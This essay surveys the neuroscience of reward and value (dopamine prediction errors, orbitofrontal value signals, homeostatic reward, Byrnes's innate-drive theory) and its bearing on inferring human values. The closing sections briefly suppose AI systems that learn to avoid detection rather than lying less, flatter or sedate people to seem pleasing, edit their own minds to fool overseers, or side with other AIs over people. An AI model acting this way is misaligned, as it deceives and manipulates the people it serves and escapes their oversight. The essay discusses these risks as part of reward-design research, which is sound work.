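Dopamine neurons also differ in how optimistic they are. In 2020, researchers from DeepMind and Harvard proposed that some neurons respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and others the reverse. In TD learning this amounts to using one learning rate for positive errors and another for negative ones, as in the equations that Avvisati and colleagues use in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024). Suppose that a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the learning rate for positive errors is three times the other, the predicted value settles where

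3 × (1 − V) = V,

which gives V = 0.75. With the rates reversed, it settles at 0.25. Together, many such neurons can represent the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average.

A reward of 0.5 would now produce an error of −0.25 in the optimistic neuron and 0.25 in the pessimistic one, so an observer can't tell from a single neuron whether the animal is pleased. Recording from many neurons would show how the animal sees the risks, but would not remove the shaping ambiguity, because subtracting Φ from every neuron's values still leaves all the errors unchanged.

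There may also be separate errors for different kinds of reward. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposes that animals learn separate values for rewards such as food and water, and weight them by current need. An animal that becomes hungry can then change its behaviour at once without relearning anything. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons will respond more to errors about some kinds of reward than others. If this is right, an observer would have to infer a separate reward for each need, and learn how the weights change as the animal eats and drinks.

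Some dopamine signals don't involve reward. Greenstreet and colleagues found a second kind of prediction error in the tail of the striatum in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). This signal reflects how unexpected an action is, and it strengthens the habit of responding to a sound in a particular way, whether or not the response is rewarded. An observer who mistook it for a reward prediction error would wrongly infer that mice find unusual actions rewarding.

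Recording from a different site may not be enough to avoid this mistake. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in rats learning which neutral cue follows which, before any reward was involved. Dopamine tracked errors in predicting these cues, including in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum that researchers most often associate with reward, so a burst there may reflect only surprise.

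### Looking backwards from rewards

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues made the most direct challenge to the prediction error theory in 2022. In their model, ANCCR, an animal learns by looking back from a reward to what came before it, whereas in TD learning it looks forward from a cue to what will follow. If a light has preceded juice more often than chance would explain, the animal learns that the light may be a cause of juice. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises the model as one in which dopamine conveys how strongly the animal associates events as cause and effect, rather than a prediction error.

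*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports evidence for this view. In standard TD models, mice learn more in an hour if they experience more pairings of a cue with a reward. Across many conditions, however, the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so the total over an hour was the same. The retrospective model explains this. A TD model could fit this result if its learning rate depended on the time between rewards, but then an observer who added up errors with a fixed α would get the wrong values.

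Another experiment appeared to favour TD learning. Qian and colleagues taught mice that a cue predicted a reward, then gave them extra rewards. The mice's response to the cue weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue preceded them. TD learning predicts this because uncued rewards make the time before the original cue more valuable, so the cue's arrival is a smaller improvement. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the mice may have generalised between the cues. Learning that some cue always comes before a reward would then preserve what they had learned about the original cue, and the result would be compatible with both theories.

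The best recent evidence for TD learning comes from the wiring of the brain. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025), researchers stimulated neurons in the nucleus accumbens that appear to represent value, and found that the response of dopamine neurons matched γV(s′) − V(s), the part of δ that compares one moment's value with the next. Under steady stimulation, where the two values are equal, TD learning predicts a response of (γ − 1)V, which is slightly negative and becomes more negative as V increases. As predicted, dopamine activity settled below its usual level, and it fell further when the stimulation was more frequent.

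This is strong evidence that the circuit can calculate TD errors, but the circuit alone can't settle how whole animals learn, which is the subject of the critics' main evidence. If dopamine instead conveys causal association, the formula for calculating r from δ doesn't apply. A large response to a cue would show that the animal had connected the cue with something important, but the observer would need a different model to work out how rewarding that thing was.

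## Whether the brain contains a utility function

Dopamine neurons signal whether things are going better or worse than expected, so an observer has to infer from this how good anything is. Utility would be easier to infer from neurons that signalled the value of each option directly, on one scale for juice, money and company. Economic theory does not guarantee that such neurons exist. If a person's choices are consistent, a utility function describes them, whether or not her brain contains one. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, recall Milton Friedman's comparison with an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry but may never have studied it.

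### Neurons that follow the value of juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two drinks in varying amounts. In one session, with water and Kool-Aid, a monkey was indifferent between one drop of its preferred drink and about four drops of the other, which puts the value of both drinks on a single scale. The firing of some neurons varied with the value of one of the drinks on offer. The firing of others varied with the value of whichever drink the monkey chose, so they would fire about equally for one drop of the preferred drink and four of the other. A third group signalled only which drink the monkey chose. The side of the screen on which a drink appeared did not affect the neurons' firing, so they were not simply preparing an eye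 movement.

A utility function gives each option a number that does not depend on the alternatives. In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) tested whether neurons encode value this way by offering three juices in pairs and varying the pair from trial to trial. Neurons that tracked the value of one juice responded to it the same way whichever juice it was paired with.

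Brain scans suggest that people have a common scale too. Vikram Chib and colleagues found one region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low behind the forehead, that tracked how much people would pay for snacks, trinkets and money, according to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed such studies in 2012 and concluded that the region represents value on a common scale. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) combined 206 scanning studies. In areas such as the anterior insula, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others, which suggests a response to anything important, good or bad. In the vmPFC and part of the ventral striatum, activity mostly rose with value, both for money and for rewards such as food.

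All this evidence is correlational. As Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari (2020), in *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, value signals might guide learning, emotion or attention instead of choice. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, therefore passed small currents through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys chose between juices. The neurons for juice A and juice B are intermixed, so they couldn't stimulate one kind alone, but each neuron adjusts its firing to the range of values on offer. Suppose a neuron's firing can rise by 20 spikes per second. If juice A is worth between 0 and 10, each unit of value adds 2 spikes per second, and if juice B is worth between 0 and 5, each unit adds 4. A current that adds 2 spikes per second to both kinds of neuron makes A seem better by 1 and B by only 0.5, so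 the monkey should choose A more often. Over 97 sessions, choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range.

But when Ballesta and colleagues applied stronger currents during one of two successive offers, the monkeys favoured the other, as if the current had disrupted the valuation under way. Much weaker currents made choices more erratic without changing the exchange rate between the juices, but only when applied during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) conclude in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* that the region helps to compare values as well as represent them.

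Experiments that switch the region off have given less consistent results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that mice chose erratically when the lateral part was silenced, whereas *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that rats chose normally with the medial part silenced. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the region for simple choices between things they have already tried, and suggest that it represents the structure of a task more generally. Experiments in which monkeys choose between juices hundreds of times a day are weak evidence about decisions people make once, such as choosing a career or spouse, though Padoa-Schioppa thinks the same circuit probably guides those too.

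### The case for choice without values

Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean the worth of a single outcome on a scale that covers every kind of good. This is closer to a reward than to the V or Q of reinforcement learning. They accept that people may work out such values when they need to, but doubt that people usually choose this way.

One objection is that researchers calculate the value of a juice from an animal's choices. When they then look for neurons that correlate with that value, neurons that track other influences on choice, such as attention, will correlate too. Even if some neurons matched the calculated values perfectly, researchers would need a case in which the animal prefers the less valuable option to establish that those neurons signal value and not just preference. They can't recognise such a case without a measure of value that is independent of choice. The same problem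 limits the stimulation experiments, in which the current made monkeys choose a juice more often. This doesn't prove that the juice seemed better to them. The monkeys also responded faster, as they do when choosing something more valuable, but the current may just have made them more vigorous.

If the neurons measure value, recordings from them can separate some mistakes from preferences. The monkeys in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* saw two juices one after the other and tended to favour the second. Their behaviour couldn't show whether they valued a juice more when it came second, or valued it the same but made an error in comparing the two. The recordings showed that the bias arose in the comparison, so it was a mistake.

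Hayden and Niv also argue that people can choose well without assigning a value to each option. Someone looking for a flat could combine rent, size and location into one number for each flat, or could compare the rents and consider size only if the rents are close. In laboratory studies, people tend to look up one attribute for every option before moving on to the next attribute, which fits the second method better. One such rule, the priority heuristic, reproduces the usual answers to the Allais paradox, which violate the independence condition.

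Learning doesn't require a value for each action either. In an actor-critic program, the critic learns how good each state is, and the actor makes an action more likely after a positive prediction error and less likely after a negative one. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then gets the most juice possible, but nobody could tell from its weights that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

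Hayden and Niv propose a way to test whether neurons represent value on a common scale. If they do, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together for the first time should match their response to a single offer of 0.1 ml. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that the actor in such a program still depends on value, because it learns from the sum of all kinds of reward. People who use heuristics must also choose between them, and some evidence suggests that they learn which to use from how well each has worked, allowing for the time and effort it took. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths found that a model of this kind explained people's choice of strategy better than three simpler models.

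These replies are a good defence of the claim that brains use value, but they offer less to an observer who wants to read a person's utilities from her brain. If value matters only during learning, recordings from her as an adult may show only the resulting tendencies to act. The value of a heuristic measures how useful a way of thinking is, not how much she wants the outcome it leads to.

### Values that depend on the menu

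In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This seems to contradict the finding with three juices. The results probably differ because Tremblay and Schultz used one pair of rewards for a whole block of trials, which gave the neurons time to adapt to it, whereas the three-juice experiment mixed the pairs and so kept the range of values constant.

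In the stimulation example, 12 spikes per second mean a value of 6 for juice A but only 3 for juice B. An observer would have to know both ranges to interpret the recordings, and the rest of the monkey's brain would need the same information. If the brain only compared firing rates, the monkey would choose an offer of B worth 4 units (16 spikes per second) over an offer of A worth 5 (10 spikes per second). *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range does not alter monkeys' preferences, so the circuit must correct for the rescaling before the choice. This is compatible with a stable utility function, since its unit is arbitrary anyway.

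Stefano Palminteri and colleagues taught people to choose between two options that sometimes won money and, separately, between two that sometimes lost it. When they then offered the worse of the winning options against the better of the losing ones, people tended to choose the one that sometimes lost money. Hayden and Niv take this as evidence that people had learned what to choose rather than what each option was worth. People might instead have learned each option's value only relative to the other option in its pair. Either way, an observer who treated these choices as revealing utilities would wrongly infer that people preferred a chance of losing money to a chance of winning it.

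Sripada gives an example in which people's preferences depend on the menu even though they know what they are choosing. An employer likes two job candidates equally, one for her personality and the other for his work ethic. If a third candidate arrives who closely resembles the first, those two split the first one's support, and the hard worker keeps his. Suppose the shares go from 50% each to 25% for each of the similar candidates and 50% for the hard worker. The Boltzmann formula would predict a third each, so an observer relying on it would conclude that the hard worker's advantage over the first candidate had risen from 0 to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, although nothing about him had changed.

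In the model Sripada favours, the employer's attention shifts between personality and work ethic, and each option gains value whenever it does well on the attribute in focus. The two similar candidates do well at the same moments, so each takes some of the choices the other would have won. Sripada accepts that preferences like these rule out a utility function in the economists' sense, and claims only that the brain assembles values on a common scale as it chooses. A perfect recording of this process would show how much the hard worker appealed to the employer on that occasion and against those rivals.

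### Wanting, liking and planning

Even a stable signal would not settle what to count as utility. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes wanting, the motivation to get something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. Rats stick out their tongues at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, as babies do, and these reactions give a measure of liking that doesn't depend on choice. In the 1990s Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' striatum. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but their faces reacted to sugar as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine pursued sweet food more eagerly but didn't appear to like it more. Berridge and Robinson think that addictive drugs similarly strengthen wanting while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

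Choices reveal wanting, and Hayden and Niv note that neuroeconomics has mostly ignored liking. A machine that served wanting would keep an addict supplied with drugs. One that served only liking would treat the addict better, but it would have no reason to help anyone pursue a goal that brings little pleasure, and its most efficient method might be to stimulate the brain directly. Wanting in Berridge's sense also differs from having a goal. A smoker who has resolved to quit but craves a cigarette still wants to smoke in Berridge's sense, whatever the smoker would say on reflection.

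Daniel Kahneman made a related distinction between decision utility, the weight that an outcome has in someone's choices, and experienced utility, how good or bad it feels from moment to moment, added up over time. In a 1993 experiment, he and his colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, about two thirds chose the longer one. It contained more pain but ended less badly, and people seem to judge such episodes mainly by their worst and last moments.

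IRL infers decision utility, so for these people it would assign the longer trial a higher utility. A machine meant to help them should at least point out that the longer trial hurts for longer. But experienced utility is not always the better guide. The gym-goer may feel worse during most workouts than she would at the bakery, and go anyway because she has promised a friend or wants to finish a race.

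Some scanning studies measure decision utility by asking people what they would pay for things. In the usual auction, a person names a price and the experimenter draws another at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys at the drawn price, so she does best to name exactly what the item is worth to her. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, limited their meta-analysis to studies that used this auction, because the varied tasks in earlier research might have mixed economic value with pleasure. The location of a signal doesn't settle whether it represents economic value or pleasure. *Economic and social values in the brain* discusses evidence that links the vmPFC to value when people receive a reward, when they learn from it and when they choose.

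A person can also have two values for the same action, one habitual and one planned. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues separated the two in 2011 with a two-step task. A player first chooses left or right. Left leads to a red screen 70% of the time and right to a blue one 70% of the time, and otherwise each leads to the other colour. On either screen the player may win money, with odds that drift. Suppose that all values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The player chooses left, reaches the blue screen by chance, and wins 1. A habitual learner credits the action that came before the win, so left is now worth 0.1 and right 0. A planner raises the value of the blue screen to 0.1 and calculates

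left: 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

right: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

Habit therefore favours left, but planning favours right. Daw and colleagues found that people used both, and that prediction errors in the ventral striatum also reflected a mixture of the two. If this player weighted them equally, left would be worth 0.065 and right 0.035, so the player would choose left again.

Both calculations start from the same rewards, so a machine has no reason to serve a habit for its own sake. If the gym moved across town, the gym-goer might set out for the old building a few times, and an assistant should remind her that it has moved. Her planned values are a better guide than her habits if she knows where the gym has gone, but the machine should aim at the rewards behind both. Sripada describes experiments in which people planned more when more was at stake, but only if planning improved their results. An observer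 might therefore learn more about what people want from high-stakes choices than from everyday ones.

### Reward and bodily need

In textbook reinforcement learning, reward is a single number that the agent receives from outside according to a fixed rule. Animals have to generate reward themselves, since juice is rewarding only because something in the brain treats it as good. This reward has many components, such as food, warmth and company, depends on the state of the body, and changes over a lifetime, for example at puberty or when someone becomes a parent.

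Bodily need can have an immediate effect. Robinson and Berridge taught rats to expect a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth when a lever appeared, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted anything salty while short of salt.

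In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed how a changing reward can follow from a fixed function. In their theory, homeostatic reinforcement learning, the body has a set point h*ᵢ for each of several quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature. Its drive D measures how far the actual levels hᵢ are from the set points:

D(h) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over the quantities, and n and m determine how sharply the drive rises with distance. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the drive,

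r = D(h) − D(h′),

where h′ is the state of the body afterwards. With only glucose to consider, and n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the set point is 10 and a meal adds 2, the rewards are:

| Glucose before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

An observer who watched only hungry animals and assigned a fixed reward of 12 to a meal would keep serving it to animals that were full. Adding the animal's glucose level to the state corrects this.

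Writing D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, the discounted rewards add up to

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change D₀, so it collects the most reward by keeping its future drives low. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence, so an animal seeking reward also looks after its body. It gains nothing by starving itself to enjoy the relief, because the relief comes after the loss and is discounted more. Without discounting, every drive except the first and last would cancel out of the total reward, and it wouldn't matter how long the animal went hungry in between.

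The reward also equals a potential-based shaping term, with Φ = −D, plus a cost of (1 − γ)D(h′) at each step. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether an animal enjoys relief or merely dislikes being away from its set points. This ambiguity is harmless for an assistant that chooses meals, because the same meals are best under both rewards in all circumstances.

Whether a machine serves the reward or the body matters more. Digestion is too slow to teach an animal what to eat, so in Keramati and Gutkin's model the brain estimates from the taste how much a food will help. A sweetener could then produce the full reward of 12 while leaving glucose at 6. A machine that maximised the reward signal would serve sweetener, while one that minimised the real drive would serve food. A person on a diet might ask for the sweetener because she cares about her weight, which this drive doesn't include.

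Set points can also change, as when a fever raises the one for temperature. An observer can always restore a fixed function by adding variables such as infection, hormones and age to the state, but each addition makes it easier to fit any behaviour at all.

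## Innate drives as the source of human values

Homeostatic reinforcement learning explains why food is rewarding to someone who is short of glucose. People also value friendship, fairness and the good opinion of others, but these don't correspond to the level of anything in the blood. Some researchers think these values grow out of innate drives too, and want to use this idea in two ways. A machine that infers what people want could start from a list of the drives, so that it needed less behaviour to learn from. Alternatively, designers could copy some of the drives into the machine's own reward function, so that it cared about people roughly as people care about each other. A machine with copied drives would have goals of its own, which assistance games are designed to avoid.

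### Mammalian values as a prior

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They take the mammalian part from Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who listed seven emotional systems that all mammals share: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief at separation, and play. Most of the circuits for these systems lie below the cortex. Care, which covers tenderness towards offspring and loved ones, involves the hypothalamus and the hormone oxytocin. *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) reduces the three parts to two, the shared reward systems and what human thought and culture have made of them.

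Sarma and Hay give the example of a household robot that works out that the family dog is nutritious but misses what the dog means to the family. A robot that expected people to have a care system would be less likely to cook the dog. It would still have much to learn from observation, because the same family may eat other animals, and a farm animal may be both pet and food.

They also hope that shared drives could help resolve conflicts. Two friends who disagree about whether to eat Indian or Italian food may find that one wants spice and the other wants noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. The values underlying disputes between cultures may be compatible too. But shared drives can also cause conflict, as when two people love the same person.

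A prior matters most when behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a father gets up every night when his baby cries, either because he cares about the baby or because he wants quiet. If both explanations predict his behaviour equally well, a machine that initially assigns a 90% probability to his caring will still assign 90% after a thousand nights. Its conclusion depends entirely on the prior, so further observation of this behaviour can't correct the prior if it is wrong.

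The neuroscience behind the prior therefore has to be right, and experts disagree about it. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, acknowledge that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett considers emotions largely a product of social inference and thinks much of the evidence for innate emotions rests on questionable interpretations. They propose that researchers identify and replicate the most important findings before anyone builds an AI on them.

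### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, wants to use innate drives as a model for an AI's reward function. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its connections start out random, and it acquires all its knowledge from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies. These include the innate drives, which send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. According to an Asterisk magazine essay about Byrnes's work, these signals are why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although their learning subsystems have much the same structure.

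The two subsystems process sensory input separately. For example, a mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape might be a bird. According to Byrnes, the genome can't attach this reaction to the mouse's visual cortex, since nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent birds. The reaction instead depends on an innate visual area in the brainstem that detects simple patterns.

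This makes more abstract values hard to explain. A researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires will probably feel ashamed. If the feeling comes from an innate circuit, something has to trigger that circuit, but no innate circuit represents scientists or mistakes.

Byrnes's solution is that the brain contains many "thought assessors", small groups of neurons that learn to predict innate reactions from activity in the cortex. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he explains how one might work for spiders:

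1. An innate circuit detects a skittering shape and raises the person's heart rate.
2. The circuit also draws attention to the shape, so that the cortex represents the spider instead of whatever she was daydreaming about.
3. A thought assessor, probably in the striatum or amygdala, compares its prediction of the arousal with what happened, and adjusts its connections to the cortex.
4. Later, the assessor's output can set off the reaction by itself, for example when someone tells her that there is a spider behind her.

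The simplest version of such learning gives each concept a weight. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the concepts now active in the cortex, and after each event, half of the error goes onto each of those weights. Suppose the person sometimes meets a spider in her cellar:

| Event | Predicted arousal | Actual arousal | New weight of "spider" | New weight of "cellar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
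| Spider in the cellar | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cellar without a spider | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the cellar | 0.75 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Cellar without a spider | 0.38 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

If the events keep alternating, the weights approach 1 and 0. An innate reaction is then attached to the concept of a spider, although the genome never specified where that concept would be. The calculation resembles temporal-difference learning, except that the assessor predicts arousal instead of reward.

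Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, for reactions such as crying, goosebumps and laughter. Fruit flies offer some support for this, since they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of their learning centre.

If assessors can trigger innate circuits, a thought can produce a reward. Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1* that this is useful because people would learn to close their eyes if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant. Rewards triggered by thoughts also make IRL harder, because they depend on what a person believes as well as on the state of the world. For example, someone who realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward now, although nothing around her has changed.

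### Laughter as a worked case

In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes applies this account to a fairly simple reaction. He accepts the common view that laughter is a play signal, like the bow with which a dog invites another dog to play. Play is practice for danger, and the signal makes a play fight less likely to turn into a real one. He proposes that a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem follows roughly this rule:

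*If there is some evidence of danger, and at the same time stronger evidence of safety, laugh.*

When a friend tickles someone's neck, the touch sets off a defensive reaction while the friend's presence signals safety. If the tickling gets too intense, the evidence of danger outweighs the evidence of safety, and the person being tickled pushes the hand away. People can't tickle themselves because their own touch doesn't startle them.

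Adults also laugh at jokes, although the rule includes nothing about them. According to Byrnes, this is because embarrassment, confusion and broken taboos have come, through learning, to produce the same danger signal. A joke often gives the listener an alarming reading and a harmless one in quick succession. Arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the signals of danger and safety overlap.

Some evidence suggests that the circuit lies below the cortex. Rats make high-pitched chirps when they play or are tickled, and rats without a cortex play much as other rats do, although Byrnes found no direct measurements of whether they still chirp. BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter* reports that people who have laughing seizures often have damage in the hypothalamus, but also in the frontal or temporal poles, which are parts of the cortex. In one study, destroying a small part of the hypothalamus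 reduced rodents' laughter more than tenfold. But other experiments suggest that this part controls defensive behaviour, so it may supply only the danger signal, or the damage may have spread to neighbouring neurons that control laughter.

Byrnes originally included a third condition, that other people are present, but dropped it in 2024. An autistic reader had told him that it didn't match their experience, and the condition, combined with his later ideas about autism, implied that autistic people never laugh. Revising the rule was reasonable, but almost any laugh can be made to fit it unless the danger and safety signals can be measured directly. Finding the neurons involved would allow a much stricter test.

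### Sympathy and approval

Sympathy is harder to explain, because an innate circuit has to respond to someone else's feelings. Byrnes proposes that when the gym-goer sees that a friend looks tense, the friend's face triggers an innate signal that she is thinking of another person. The signal briefly cuts off her attention to her own body, so the part of her cortex that models feelings settles on the feeling that best fits her friend. A thought assessor that has learned to predict her own displeasure from activity in that part of the cortex now responds to her friend's displeasure. Because the signal for another person is on, the steering subsystem treats the assessor's output as her friend's displeasure.

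Byrnes describes what happens next with diagrams, but the core of it amounts to a product:

r = f × k × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, and is negative for displeasure. The factor f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and k is how much is at stake in the encounter. Suppose her neighbour and her boss are both friends with f = 0.5, and k is 0.5 for the neighbour and 2 for the boss. If both look displeased (p = −1), her reward is −0.25 from the neighbour and −1 from the boss.

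The same circuit would also make people want approval. It responds strongly to eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about her. She therefore learns to want her friend to feel pleased *with her*, as well as pleased in general. Byrnes distinguishes four kinds of reward that the circuit can produce:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
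|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants them to be happy | Approval: she wants them to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants them to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

Byrnes uses approval reward to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow the norms of those they admire. Imagining approval is also slightly rewarding, and he guesses that a typical person may imagine it thousands of times a day. If the gym-goer pictures her friend's admiration while putting on her shoes, she gets a reward for setting out. An observer who correctly inferred that reward might conclude that she likes the trip and fail to predict that she will stop going if her friend loses interest in fitness.

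These rewards also have bad effects. Someone who sympathises finds another person's suffering unpleasant, which gives them a reason to help, but also a reason to look away or to decide that the sufferer is an enemy or is doing fine. Sympathy also favours making people feel better over doing what they want. For example, it gives some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, although Byrnes thinks the desire for approval usually prevents this.

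He considers the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and nobody has found the neurons that he thinks distinguish friends from enemies. He is much more confident about the two subsystems and the thought assessors.

### The case for copying human drives

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls for research into rewards that would make an AI care about people. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest on how to maximise it. Choosing a reward is difficult. For example, if a reward function can only penalise lies that somebody detects, it in effect penalises getting caught. Human drives may suggest an alternative because they respond partly to thoughts, so a person can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody has discovered.

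His case for studying the brain's reward function rests on four premises:

1. The cortex and the rest of the learning subsystem learn from scratch.
2. All human motives therefore trace back to innate circuits in the steering subsystem.
3. Neuroscientists can work out what those circuits compute.
4. An AI with a suitably edited version of them would care about people.

The evidence that the cortex learns from scratch is mostly indirect. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This makes sense if evolution put most of its specific instructions there and left the cortex as a general learner. But the same few cell types could form different innate circuits in different parts of the cortex. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold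 that the mind contains many mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. If some of these are in the cortex, decoding the steering subsystem would miss part of what motivates people. The theory of thought assessors depends only on the weaker premise that the genome can't specify concepts like "colleague", which is hard to dispute.

Experiments on the hypothalamus support an innate basis for some social motives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified circuits in mice that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company. The care system that Sarma and Hay describe suggests that parenting also has an innate basis. These findings can't establish that every motive has an innate source. Even an innate drive may leave most of the content to learning, as it does in songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine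 neurons signal whether each note is closer to the remembered song or further from it, but its brain suppresses these error signals when it sings to a mate. The drive to copy an older bird is innate but the song is learned, so someone who decoded only the innate circuits couldn't work out the tune.

Beren Millidge, who worked on the *Reward Bases* model of dopamine, argues that human values are mainly social and linguistic. In his account, once people have enough food and safety, innate rewards are too sparse to determine most of what they do. People learn concepts such as honesty by predicting the language around them, much as a language model does. These concepts gain value through praise and blame, and through association with words like "good". The cortex also sends signals to the areas that produce reward, so a concept can become rewarding in its own right. Millidge thinks this explains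 why logically unrelated political opinions tend to go together. People who approve of one opinion come to approve of another that they often hear alongside it.

Byrnes agrees that culture is important, since approval reward makes people adopt the norms of those they admire. Byrnes and Millidge disagree about whether learned values can last without support from innate rewards. Byrnes thinks a desire fades if it stops predicting reward, while Millidge thinks the cortex can sustain it. Some people understand moral language well but care little about others, which Byrnes attributes to weak sympathy and approval rewards. This suggests that exposure to culture is not enough to make people care about others. But values differ so much between cultures that a complete list of innate drives would still leave most of their content unspecified. If Millidge is right, developers can ignore the hypothalamus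 and concentrate on getting an AI to act on the value concepts it has already learned.

Innate circuits should be easier to interpret than the cortex, because their connections to the body indicate their function. For example, some hypothalamic neurons become active when an animal needs food, making it hungry and causing it to conserve energy, so their role is fairly clear. But the circuit for laughter, which Byrnes considers an easy case, has not yet been found. Asterisk's essay estimates that testing Byrnes's theory would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

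The weakest premise is that an edited version would make an AI care about people. A designer could remove spite by fixing f at a positive value, so that the AI treated everyone as a friend. But its reward would still depend on how pleased people *seem*, which would give it a reason to flatter or sedate them. Removing the desire for approval might reduce flattery, but would also remove what Byrnes thinks keeps sympathy in check. A very capable AI might also edit its own mind and fool everyone it knows, which people can't easily do. It might sympathise with other AIs and not with people. Byrnes has "strong concerns" that approval reward won't work in an advanced AI, although he hasn't ruled it out.

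### Whether future AI will resemble the brain

Copying the brain's reward function is useful only if future AI learns in a similar way. Asterisk's essay accepts that if language models are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from a different, brain-like kind of AI, and estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance focus on language models instead. In his call for research, he contrasts a person, who can learn to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. One reader replied that a learner driver already has years of everyday experience, and that engineers designed the roads for human abilities.

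A year after that call, the leading systems are still language models with reinforcement learning added. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence against Byrnes's view that language models can't go far beyond existing human knowledge. In June 2026 he compared them to chess engines, which keep improving but will never take over the world. Mathematics and software offer unusually clear feedback, so success there is weaker evidence that language models could found and run a company, his main example of what they can't do.

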